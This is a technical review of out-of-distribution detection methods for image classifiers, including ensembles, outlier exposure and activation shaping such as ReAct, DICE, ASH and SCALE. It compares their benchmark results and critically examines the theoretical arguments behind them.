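Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD data. Their figures are averages over five training runs. They report disagreement as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity in the formula above.

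| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | On corrupted CIFAR-10 | On house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.3% | 31.8% | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 92.4% | 19.9% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| MC dropout | 88.4% | 32.4% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 88.8% | 29.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Only the deep ensemble clearly improved detection. Its disagreement was 7.5 times as high on house numbers as on CIFAR-10. Its members also became less sure individually. Their average entropy, which is the total entropy minus the disagreement, rose from about 0.10 on CIFAR-10 to 0.55 on house numbers, where disagreement accounts for only a third of the total. The members also disagreed a good deal about heavily corrupted pictures of known classes, which a full-spectrum detector should accept.

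In a smaller test with handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class, even on distorted and OOD images. They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishing fraction of the weight settings available to a deep ensemble. The proof is weaker evidence than the measurements, since a vanishing fraction of all settings can still include very different networks. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with wider networks and 250 to 375 passes through the training data, compared with 75 here. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to network size, but they haven't tested the larger networks.

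A last-layer ensemble saves even more computation because it shares the whole network except for the final layer, of which it has M copies, or "heads". Gillis and colleagues found that the heads tend to converge on the same function, which they attribute to the shared layers. When those layers are frozen, convexity is a simpler explanation. Training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem with no separate local minima, so heads with different random starts all move towards much the same predictions.

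Forcing the heads' weights to point in different directions did little to fix this. On a small CIFAR network, it left the variance of the heads' predictions at 0.00005, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble. Gillis and colleagues instead penalized correlations between the heads' activations, which raised the variance to 0.009. Detection evidently doesn't improve in proportion to diversity, because the gains there were much smaller. On a frozen ResNet-18, the far-OOD AUROC rose from 89.2% to 91.2% and the near-OOD AUROC from 84.3% to 85.8%. On a Wide ResNet, the far-OOD gain was similar, but the near-OOD result hardly changed.

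*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes an ensemble from a single trained network. For each member, the method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that its output on a set of familiar images stays nearly the same.

Suppose two features a and b are always equal on familiar images, and the next layer computes a + b. The random change doubles a. The weights closest to the original 1 and 1 that restore the old output on familiar images are 0.6 for the doubled feature and 0.8 for b. If a = b = 2, the original network gives 4 and the new member gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. For an unfamiliar image with a = 4 and b = 0, the original still gives 4 but the new member gives 4.8. The two would still agree on an unfamiliar image where a and b are equal, and Quint acknowledges that not every shift raises the ensemble's uncertainty. Quint applied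 the method to CIFAR-10 and to a vision transformer for ImageNet-1K. The method greatly reduces the computation needed to build an ensemble and the space needed to store it, but running the members still takes most of the usual computation.

### Leave-out training against an ordinary ensemble

No one seems to have published the cleanest test, which would be to train five ordinary networks on all the classes, give them the same temperature and input nudge as the leave-out ensemble, and compare the two ensembles. Vyas and colleagues do show histograms of detection scores with and without the margin loss, and the scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap less with it. But they give no error rates without the loss, and they don't say whether the networks trained without it had left out any classes.

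Leaving classes out seems to have helped on photographs of objects. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble closed 29% of the gap between a single network's AUROC and 100%. On cropped Tiny ImageNet without the black frame, ODIN with one DenseNet had an AUROC of 86.5% when tuned on other outliers. Closing 29% of its gap would give about 90%, while the leave-out ensemble reached 96.8%. This estimate is rough because the 29% comes from a different data set and network. The cosine ensemble of Techapanurak and colleagues did better still, reaching 98.3% on the same images, although every network in it learned every class. On house numbers, leave-out did slightly worse than the plain MSP of one network.

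The closest to a direct comparison comes from Chen and colleagues' work on Split-Ensemble, whose submodels each learn one group of classes and treat the rest as OOD. They compared it with a single ResNet-18 and an ordinary four-member ensemble. The table gives AUROCs, with averages calculated from their results for individual test sets.

| Known classes | OOD images | Single network | Ordinary ensemble of four | Split-Ensemble |
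|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six real-image sets | 90.4% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of two noise sets | 94.8% | 87.1% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six real-image sets | 83.4% | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of two noise sets | 49.9% | 64.2% | 75.7% |

When trained on CIFAR-10, Split-Ensemble beat the ordinary ensemble by about a point on real images, with roughly a quarter of the computation. When trained on CIFAR-100, it did no better than a single network on real images, so its reported gain of 8.1 points comes from the noise sets. It did slightly worse than the single network when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images, which differ from CIFAR-100 in content but hardly in style.

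The ordinary ensemble's results also suggest that something may have gone wrong with the baselines. Averaging four networks raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.9% to 80.1%, as expected, but lowered the AUROC on five of the six real-image sets and left the sixth unchanged. When Chen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the known data, the ordinary ensemble scored below 50% on every test set. Split-Ensemble also differs from these baselines in architecture and loss, so even if it had clearly outperformed them, the comparison wouldn't have isolated the effect of leaving classes out.

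One of their ablations compares ways to label the left-out images. With five groups, training submodels to put all the probability on an extra "OOD" class gave an AUROC of 77.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Spreading a little of the probability evenly over the known classes raised this to 78.1%. With two groups, the gain was larger, from 76.0% to 78.1%.

### Training on real outliers

That softer label comes from outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018. Outlier exposure trains one network on the known classes and, at the same time, on a separate collection of outlier images. For K known classes the loss is

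Loss = average of −log p_y over ID images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ over outliers

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K, and the constant λ sets its weight. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 adds 2.03 to the second average, while one with equal probabilities adds 1.10, the minimum. Unlike the margin loss, this penalty applies to each outlier separately and keeps pushing its probabilities closer together until they are equal. Vyas and colleagues found that removing their cap led to overfitting, but they left out at most 20 classes per network. OpenOOD's outlier collection for CIFAR has 597 classes, and a collection that large is much harder for a network to memorise.

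Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), which Qing Yu and Kiyoharu Aizawa proposed in 2019, combines outlier data with a kind of ensemble, two output heads on one shared network. Both heads learn to classify the known images, and a further loss term pushes their predictions apart on unlabelled outliers. Disagreement in a deep ensemble is a by-product of random starts, whereas MCD trains for it directly, which should prevent the heads from making the same predictions on the outliers used in training. They may not disagree on other outliers.

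Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on OpenOOD v1.5, with three training runs each. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 88.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| MCD | 91.0% | 77.1% | 74.7% | 83.6% | 88.9% |

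Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD results of any method on both CIFAR benchmarks and lowered classification accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets it reached 96.0%, slightly below the 96.7% of LogitNorm, which uses no outliers. MCD helped on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-100. There are no results for ImageNet-1K, because OpenOOD supplies no training outliers for it and no method of this kind had shown success at that scale.

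According to Zhang and colleagues, the pattern arises because the training outliers for CIFAR resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both come from ImageNet. The averages don't show how much the scores on the two test sets differ, and the difference could be large. For example, the 88.3% AUROC reported for CIFAR-100 could be the average of 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10, and 76.6% is below the MSP's average.

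*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the outliers usually come from a different data set than the known classes, so the network can learn to recognise the data set instead of the unfamiliar content. A CIFAR network trained with ImageNet outliers could then reject Tiny ImageNet images by their style.

The ImageNet-200 results support this explanation. There, the known classes and the training outliers both come from ImageNet, so picture style gives nothing away, and outlier exposure improved the near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points. On the CIFAR benchmarks it gained about seven and eight points. (The larger images and the greater number of classes may also have made a difference.)

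This benchmark is also close to a leave-out experiment with a single classifier and unusually many left-out classes, since the network learns 200 ImageNet classes and treats the other 800 as outliers. The small near-OOD gain and the one-point loss on the far-OOD sets suggest that left-out classes add little to one network unless something else, such as the input nudge, helps separate outliers from the known classes.

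### Choosing the stand-ins

Left-out classes require no extra data and come from the same source as the remaining classes, so the network can't separate the two by image style. However, they cover few kinds of outlier. With CIFAR-10 split into five groups, each leave-out classifier trains on two kinds of outlier, and nothing in the ensemble's training comes from outside the ten known classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), which argues more broadly that standard detectors measure the wrong thing, includes an experiment on this problem. A ResNet-18 was trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It was then tested on rejecting the other CIFAR-100 classes. It did well on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.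 Each leave-out classifier on CIFAR-10 also has only two outlier classes. The experiment put outliers in an extra class, an approach that also did badly in the leave-out ablation, so a loss that spreads probability evenly might transfer somewhat better.

A large outlier collection covers more, but someone has to assemble it. If it contains pictures of known classes, training on it makes the network less confident on them. UDG tries to avoid this by clustering a mixed pool of images and picking out those that seem to belong to known classes. In the OpenOOD tests on ImageNet-200, its near-OOD AUROC was only 74.3%, and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training. *Predictive Sample Assignment* sorts the pool into three groups instead of two to make the ID and OOD groups more reliable.

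A detector looks better than it is when the outlier data it uses overlaps with the test outliers. The Tiny ImageNet case shows that drawing both from the same source can be enough to cause this.

Other methods generate their own outliers, so they don't need an outside collection. VOS assumes that the penultimate activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and generates artificial activations at the edges of the classes. NPOS drops the Gaussian assumption and finds the edges using distances to nearest neighbours. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which presents another method of this kind, also describes a 2025 approach that generates varied outliers from ID data using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a technique for sampling from complicated distributions.

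The OpenOOD results for invented outliers are modest. VOS had a near-OOD AUROC of 87.7% on CIFAR-10, 80.9% on CIFAR-100 and 82.5% on ImageNet-200, all within 0.2 points of a fair baseline, the energy score of an ordinary network. Its only noticeable gain over that baseline was on CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, from 79.8% to 81.3%. NPOS did very well on ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets, at 94.5%, but its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 was 79.4%, four points below the MSP. Outliers invented at the edge of a class in feature space may not resemble the features of real unfamiliar objects, especially if the network already places those objects inside a known class.

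Realism also matters in object detection. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains detectors on street scenes with artificial outliers and finds that detection depends more on how well the outliers are annotated than on how many there are.

Later work has mostly given left-out classes a smaller role. The 2026 tuning method of Mondal and colleagues uses them only to choose the settings of post-hoc detectors. There are too few settings to memorise the left-out images, so poor coverage does less harm than when the same images are used to train a whole network.

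## How does activation shaping work?

Activation shaping changes a trained classifier's penultimate-layer activations before the last layer computes the logits. Unlike leave-out training and outlier exposure, it requires no further training. The detection score is usually the energy score.

ReAct lowers the largest activations. ASH removes the smaller ones, and its stronger versions also change the remaining activations. DICE, a closely related method, removes weights from the last layer instead of changing the activations.

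### ReAct: capping the largest activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) builds on an observation about a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each unit's average activation over many ImageNet images was nearly the same. For iNaturalist photographs, the averages varied widely across units, and a few were very high. Such large activations can raise the logit of a known class and make the classifier confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes.

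ReAct therefore caps every activation hᵢ at a constant c and computes the logits z from the capped values:

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

z = Wᵀh̄ + b

W contains the last layer's weights, and b contains its bias terms. Sun and colleagues chose c so that 90% of the activations on ID data lie below it, which gave c = 1.00 for the ResNet-50. They picked 90% from seven candidates using images of Gaussian noise as validation outliers, so the choice didn't depend on real OOD photographs.

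A simple model shows why a cap can lower OOD scores more than ID scores. Suppose an activation follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, except that negative values become zero. The cap then lowers its average by

σφ(k) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(k)), where k = (c − μ)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.04 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. Doubling the spread makes the cap remove almost five times as much. A longer tail of high values has a similar effect, and Sun and colleagues found both a wide spread and a long upper tail in the activations of OOD images.

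The argument is weaker in the step from activations to logits. Sun and colleagues assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. They point out that adding a constant to every weight would ensure this without changing the class probabilities. But adding the constant would change the energy score. The argument therefore doesn't cover every network, and the measurements are better evidence for the method.

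ReAct cut the FPR95 of the energy score from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist, and from 58.4% to 31.4% on average over four OOD sets. The results depend heavily on where the cap is set. Capping only the top 1% of activations gave an average of 44.6%, and a cap at the 65th percentile gave 74.6%, which is worse than using no cap.

Capping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy, from 75.1% to 73.8%. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the capped activations for the detection score and the original ones for the prediction. This requires running the last layer twice, which adds about two million multiplications to the billions the network already performs.

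Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation causes the large activations. This step inside the network subtracts a unit's average value and divides by its standard deviation. The network estimates both from its training images, so they may not suit OOD images. When Sun and colleagues normalised a batch of iNaturalist images with the batch's own statistics, the abnormal activations disappeared. The AUROC reached 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for the plain energy score. A real detector can't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD.

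Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, though, because networks with other kinds of normalisation also had abnormal activations on OOD images. ReAct reduced the average FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8% in a network with weight normalisation, and from 66.3% to 51.6% in one with group normalisation.

OOD images do not always produce larger activations than ID images. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) sorted each image's activations by size and averaged the sorted lists. The top activations were larger for OOD images than for ID images in an ImageNet classifier, as ReAct assumes, but smaller in a CIFAR-10 classifier.

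### DICE: dropping connections from the last layer

In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) found that when an image belongs to a class, only some units contribute much to the weighted sum that forms that class's logit. OOD images also activate many of the other units, which adds noise to the logit.

DICE measures how much unit i usually contributes to class c by averaging over the training images:

vᵢc = average of wᵢc · hᵢ(x)

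It keeps the weights with the k largest contributions and sets all the others to zero:

z = (M ∘ W)ᵀh + b

The mask M has a 1 for each weight DICE keeps and a 0 for each weight it drops. The symbol ∘ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. On ImageNet, DICE drops 70% of the roughly two million weights in the last layer of ResNet-50.

Suppose three units feed the logit for "dog", with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.8 and average activations of 2, 1 and 1. Their contributions are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.8. If DICE drops one connection, it drops the third, which has the lowest contribution. Ordinary pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, would drop the second. So DICE can remove strong connections if they lower the logit.

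The choice of which weights to remove makes a large difference. With the same share of weights removed, DICE had an average FPR95 of 34.8% on the four ImageNet test sets, while ordinary pruning had 52.8%. Removing weights at random gave 76.3%, much worse than the 58.4% of the untouched network. Combining DICE with ReAct gave 27.3%, better than either alone.

Sun and Li attribute the improvement to lower variance. If the contributions vary independently, the variance of a logit is the sum of their variances, so dropping some of them makes the logits of OOD images less variable. But dropping weights at random also reduces variance, and it made detection worse, so the average gap between ID and OOD logits must matter too. In a CIFAR-100 classifier, DICE widened the gap between the average top ID and OOD logits from 6.67 with all the weights to 7.92 with 90% of them removed.

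### ASH: keeping only an input's largest activations

ReAct uses ID data to set its cap, and DICE uses training data to measure contributions. ASH needs only the activations of the input it is scoring, plus a percentage p that the engineer chooses in advance. Djurisic and colleagues describe three variants, which all begin in the same way:

1. Find the p-th percentile of this input's activations.
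2. Add up all the activations to get s₁.
3. Set every activation below the percentile to zero.

ASH-P passes the remaining activations to the last layer unchanged. ASH-B sets all n remaining activations to s₁/n, where s₁ is the sum of all activations before pruning. ASH-S multiplies each remaining activation by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is the sum of the remaining activations. When ASH prunes 90% of activations (p = 90), it keeps about 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048.

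The table compares the variants on two vectors of five activations, one peaked, (6, 3, 1, 0, 0), and one flat, (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1). ASH keeps the top two values of each. The table also includes ReAct with a cap of 2.

| Treatment | Peaked vector | Total | Flat vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 10 |
| ReAct | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 2, 2, 2, 1.5, 1 | 8.5 |
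| ASH-P | 6, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 3, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 5.5 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 18.2, 9.1, 0, 0, 0 | 27.3 | 18.5, 15.4, 0, 0, 0 | 33.9 |

Suppose for simplicity that the top logit equals the total activation and the other logits are far lower. The energy score is then almost equal to the total, so both vectors score about 10 before shaping. ReAct lowers the peaked vector's score by about 5 but the flat vector's by only about 1.5, so the flat vector now looks more in-distribution.

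ASH-P has the opposite effect because the peaked vector has most of its activation in its top two values. ASH-S reverses the order again, with a factor of exp(10/9) = 3.04 for the peaked vector and exp(10/5.5) = 6.16 for the flat one. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) note in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the ratio s₁/s₂ rises when activation is spread over many units and falls when a few units hold most of it.

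If no activation is negative, the scaling in ASH-S more than offsets the loss from pruning. After ASH-S, the total is s₂ · exp(s₁/s₂). With r = s₁/s₂, this equals s₁ · exp(r)/r, which grows with r when r is above 1. The surviving activations can't add up to more than the original total, so r is at least 1 and the scaling factor exp(r) is at least e, or about 2.72. Of two inputs with the same original total, the one that loses more to pruning therefore ends up with the larger total.

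ASH-B turns both vectors into (5, 5, 0, 0, 0). It preserves the total and the identity of the most active units but discards everything else. In a real network this can still separate two inputs, because different units survive and each has its own weights. (Guglielmo and Masana list the constant in ASH-B as the average of the survivors, which would give 4.5 for the peaked vector and 2.75 for the flat one. The original algorithm divides the sum from before pruning.)

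A later method, SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), multiplies all the activations by the ASH-S factor and removes none, so the predicted class stays the same.

### The original ImageNet results

Djurisic and colleagues used the same four OOD sets as the ReAct and DICE experiments: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places. They tested ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2, a smaller network suited to phones. The table gives averages over the four sets.

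| Method | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | MobileNet-v2, FPR95 | MobileNet-v2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 82.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |
| Energy score | 58.4% | 86.2% | 62.4% | 84.9% |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% | 45.0% | 89.5% |
| DICE | 34.8% | 90.8% | 41.9% | 89.6% |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.3% | 93.4% | 31.6% | 92.7% |
| ASH-P | 50.3% | 89.0% | 57.2% | 87.3% |
| ASH-B | 22.7% | 95.1% | 35.7% | 92.1% |
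| ASH-S | 22.8% | 95.1% | 38.7% | 91.0% |

On ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S had the best averages. Removing the smaller activations helped a little, as the ASH-P result shows, but most of the improvement came from changing the activations that remained.

ASH-S had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct because of its result on Textures, where it scored 11.9% against ReAct's 47.3%. That difference is large enough to account for the whole gap between their averages. ASH-S also did better on iNaturalist (11.5% against 20.4%) but worse on the two scene datasets, SUN (28.0% against 24.2%) and Places (39.8% against 33.9%). ASH-B beat ReAct on all four test sets, though only by 0.4 points on Places.

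On MobileNet-v2, DICE with ReAct did better than any version of ASH. Djurisic and colleagues tried several settings of that combination and reported the best, which may have helped it slightly. But *Catalyst* (2026), which introduces a newer shaping method, reports very similar results from a new evaluation: 31.1% for DICE with ReAct and 38.7% for ASH-S.

The same evaluation also covers ResNet-34, where DICE with ReAct had an FPR95 of 26.3% and ASH-S had 29.3%, and DenseNet-121, where they had 29.3% and 30.3%. So ASH-S beat the combination on only one of the four networks, ResNet-50. The newer method combined with ReAct did better still on all four, and its best version had an FPR95 of 17.0% on ResNet-50.

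ASH keeps its advantage on ResNet-50 when tested on a harder collection of images. Guglielmo and Masana reran the methods, each at its best setting, on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, which include near-OOD images. The average AUROC was 84.0% for the energy score, 87.2% for ReAct, 88.8% for ASH-B and 89.7% for ASH-S. DICE, at 83.8%, no longer improved on the energy score.

### How many activations to remove

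Djurisic and colleagues set the percentage p to 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S, which gave the best or nearly the best results on ResNet-50. ASH-S isn't very sensitive to p, with an FPR95 of 26.6% at p = 80, 22.8% at p = 90 and 26.0% at p = 95. Even at p = 70, its FPR95 was 31.6%, far below ASH-P's 50.3%, so the different settings don't explain why ASH-S did so much better.

A setting that suits one network can be poor for another. On DenseNet-121, ASH-B at p = 65 had an FPR95 of 47.1%, only slightly better than the energy score's 50.4%. At p = 90, its FPR95 was 30.4%. On VGG-16, an older image network, ASH-S at p = 90 had an FPR95 of 52.1%, only slightly better than the energy score's 54.3%. Raising p to 99 reduced the FPR95 to 41.5%. ASH needs no training data to compute its threshold, but an engineer with a new network still needs some way to choose p.

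Removing most of the activations has a surprisingly small effect on classification. ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet test images correctly without ASH. With ASH-S, the accuracy was 76.01% at p = 65 and 74.98% at p = 90, and only at extreme settings did it drop sharply, to 65.0% at p = 99. ASH-P has the same accuracy as ASH-S, because multiplying all the survivors by one positive factor leaves the order of the logits unchanged, apart from any effect of the bias terms. (Djurisic and colleagues write that the scaling doesn't affect the softmax output, but this is true only of the ranking.)

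ASH-B had an accuracy of 74.12% at p = 65 and did best when p was between 80 and 90. At a lower p, it keeps more activations but replaces their individual values with a single shared value. At p = 0, all 2,048 activations become equal, so the last layer receives the same pattern for every image.

Djurisic and colleagues present ASH's small loss of accuracy as an advantage over ReAct, which they say lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 73.75%. But Sun and colleagues measured 75.08% for the same kind of network without ReAct, so the 76.13% and 73.75% figures probably come from slightly different test procedures. Against the 75.08% baseline, ReAct loses 1.3 points, about the same as the 1.2 points ASH-S loses at p = 90. As with ReAct, predicting the class from the original activations avoids the loss.

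### Thresholds, placement and random values

Because ASH uses percentiles, it keeps the same share of activations for every image. Djurisic and colleagues also tried a single threshold for all images, calculated from the training data. With p = 90, this raised the FPR95 of ASH-S from 22.8% to 54.7%. With p = 80, the FPR95 reached 60.8%, worse than that of the energy score without shaping.

One likely reason is that a fixed threshold removes nearly all the activations from an image when they are weak. If s₁ is 20 and only 2 remains after pruning, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, so an image that barely activates the network could get an enormous score. But ASH-B has no exponential factor, and a fixed threshold also raised its FPR95 at p = 90, from 27.6% to 48.3%. Keeping a constant share of the activations therefore seems to help in another way too. For ASH-B, the fixed threshold did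 slightly better only at p = 99 (41.7% against 45.4%).

The effect of ASH also depends on where in the network it is applied. ResNet-50 has four large blocks of layers, followed by the penultimate activations. The table shows the effect of removing 90% of the activations at different points.

| Position | Variant | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 | ASH-P | 93.6% | 28.6% |
| End of block 2 | ASH-P | 70.5% | 62.8% |
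| End of block 3 | ASH-P | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| End of block 3 | ASH-S | 98.5% | 5.2% |
| End of block 4 | ASH-S | 34.7% | 75.8% |
| Penultimate activations | ASH-S | 22.8% | 75.0% |

In the first three blocks, ASH made detection worse than it was with the plain energy score. Removing 90% of the third block's activations barely reduced accuracy, but rescaling the remaining ones ruined it, probably because the later layers had learned to work with activations of a certain size. Only a linear layer follows the penultimate activations, so rescaling them harms the prediction much less. Sun and colleagues also found that ReAct worked best on the penultimate activations.

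Replacing the exponential in ASH-S with a plain factor of s₁/s₂ raised FPR95 from 22.8% to 36.7%. The plain factor restores every input's total to its value before pruning, since s₂ · (s₁/s₂) = s₁. In the example, the peaked and flat vectors would both return to 10, whereas the exponential gives the flat vector a higher total.

One experiment replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. FPR95 still improved from the energy score's 58.4% to 45.4% at p = 65 and 51.2% at p = 80. At p = 90, FPR95 was slightly worse than the energy score's, at 59.4%, but AUROC was still better (87.9% against 86.2%). With p = 65, about 717 activations per image are replaced with random values, so all images have nearly the same total activation. Apart from chance, the score can then depend only on which units were most active. This evidently provides a good deal of information about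 whether an image is familiar, but the activation values add to it, since ASH-B had an FPR95 of 22.7% at the same p.

Shaping also works with scores other than the energy score. On ImageNet, adding ASH lowered the FPR95 of the MSP from 64.8% to 37.9% and that of ODIN from 50.8% to 28.6%. ASH-S with the energy score did better, at 22.8%. ReAct also works better with the energy score, and lowered the FPR95 of the MSP only from 67.0% to 58.3%. The energy score's advantage makes sense if shaping mainly changes the overall level of the logits, which the energy score measures directly. Adding ASH to ReAct lowered the FPR95 from 31.4% to 24.9%, which is slightly worse than ASH-S without ReAct.

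## Why does rescaling activations separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

Djurisic and colleagues conjectured that ASH works because large networks produce more features than they need, and removing most of them cleans up the representation. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (ICLR 2024), Kai Xu, Rongyu Chen and colleagues argue instead that removing activations makes detection worse, and that ASH-S succeeds only because it also enlarges the activations that remain.

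Their own method, SCALE, therefore applies the ASH-S factor to every activation and removes none. With s₁ again the sum of all the activations and s₂ the sum of those above the p-th percentile, it computes

r = s₁/s₂

z = Wᵀ(exp(r) · h) + b

and then takes the energy score of the logits z. The table applies both methods to the peaked and flat vectors from the ASH example, counting the top two activations in s₂.

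| Treatment | Peaked vector | Total | Flat vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 18.2, 9.1, 0, 0, 0 | 27.3 | 18.5, 15.4, 0, 0, 0 | 33.9 |
| SCALE | 18.2, 9.1, 3.0, 0, 0 | 30.4 | 18.5, 15.4, 12.3, 9.2, 6.2 | 61.6 |

The flat vector's scaling factor is about twice the peaked vector's. ASH-S loses most of that difference because it first removes 45% of the flat vector's total and only 10% of the peaked vector's. SCALE keeps the difference, so the flat vector's total ends up about twice the peaked vector's.

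### Why familiar images should get the larger factor

This helps only if ID images have flatter activations than OOD images. Kai Xu and colleagues derive this difference from two assumptions. The first is that an image's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, except that the network sets negative values to zero. The second is that ID images have a higher mean than OOD images and the same variance, so the ratio γ = μ/σ is larger for ID images.

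Their proposition is that, for some range of p, the top activations then hold a smaller share of the total in ID images than in OOD images. The argument has four steps:

1. The average activation, counting the zeros, is μΦ(γ) + σφ(γ), where φ and Φ are again the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.
2. The average of the activations above the p-th percentile is μ + C(p)σ. Here C(p) = φ(m)/(1 − p), and m is the p-th percentile of the standard Gaussian. C(p) is the same for ID and OOD images.
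3. The share held by the top activations is therefore s₂/s₁ = (1 − p)(γ + C(p)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)).
4. This share falls as γ rises, so ID images have the smaller share and the larger r.

The published proof reaches its last step through two approximations that it doesn't need. Differentiating the top units' share of total activation shows that the share falls as γ rises whenever the p-th percentile is above zero, which is true of any setting that counts only active units in s₂. With p = 85, an image with γ = 1 has 35% of its activation in the top 15% of units and a scaling factor of 16.9, while an image with γ = 0.5 has 44% and a factor of 9.6. Pruning would remove 65% of the activation from the first image and only 56% from the second, which is why Kai Xu and colleagues expect pruning to bring ID and OOD scores closer together.

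The evidence for the assumptions is mixed. A chi-square test of the Gaussian shape gave average p-values between 0.08 for iNaturalist and 0.30 for ImageNet, and Kai Xu and colleagues take any average above 0.05 as support. This threshold is too lenient, because p-values average about 0.5 when the assumption is true. They also found a lower γ for every OOD set than for ImageNet, and the factors for ImageNet and iNaturalist images were clearly separated. Kim and colleagues confirmed on a ResNet-50 that r is larger for ImageNet images than for images from five OOD sets. This did not hold for two transformers, whose activations can be negative.

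Guglielmo and Masana computed γ for the four standard OpenOOD benchmarks, all on networks without negative activations. In three of the four, ID images did not have the larger ratio. At its best setting, SCALE improved on the energy score's AUROC on three benchmarks: from 80.2% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100, from 87.5% to 90.3% on ImageNet-200 and from 84.0% to 90.4% on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 90.0% to 85.2%. So SCALE must have helped on at least two of the three benchmarks where its main assumption fails.

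The claim that pruning does harm is also too strong. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone raised the average AUROC on ImageNet from 86.2% to 89.0%, and Guglielmo and Masana measured a smaller gain, from 84.0% to 85.4%. Kai Xu and colleagues report that the AUROC falls steadily as they prune more. These findings can be consistent if moderate pruning helps and heavier pruning gradually reverses the gain. The proposition concerns the total activation, but the energy score depends on the logits. Many small activations may add more noise than evidence to a logit, which was the idea behind DICE.

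The explanation of the best setting has a smaller problem. SCALE's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rises from 79.3% at p = 65 to 81.4% at p = 85, then drops to 73.4% at p = 95. Kai Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a fall in C(p), but by their own formula C(p) keeps rising, from 1.55 at p = 85 to 2.06 at p = 95. It is more plausible that, as they also suggest, r becomes unreliable at p = 95, where s₂ depends on only about 102 of 2,048 units.

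### What the factor does to the score

SCALE can improve detection only because it multiplies the activations by a factor that differs between images. Using the same factor for every image would barely help. If every logit grew tenfold, the gap between ID and OOD logits would also grow tenfold, but the images' ranking by top logit would not change.

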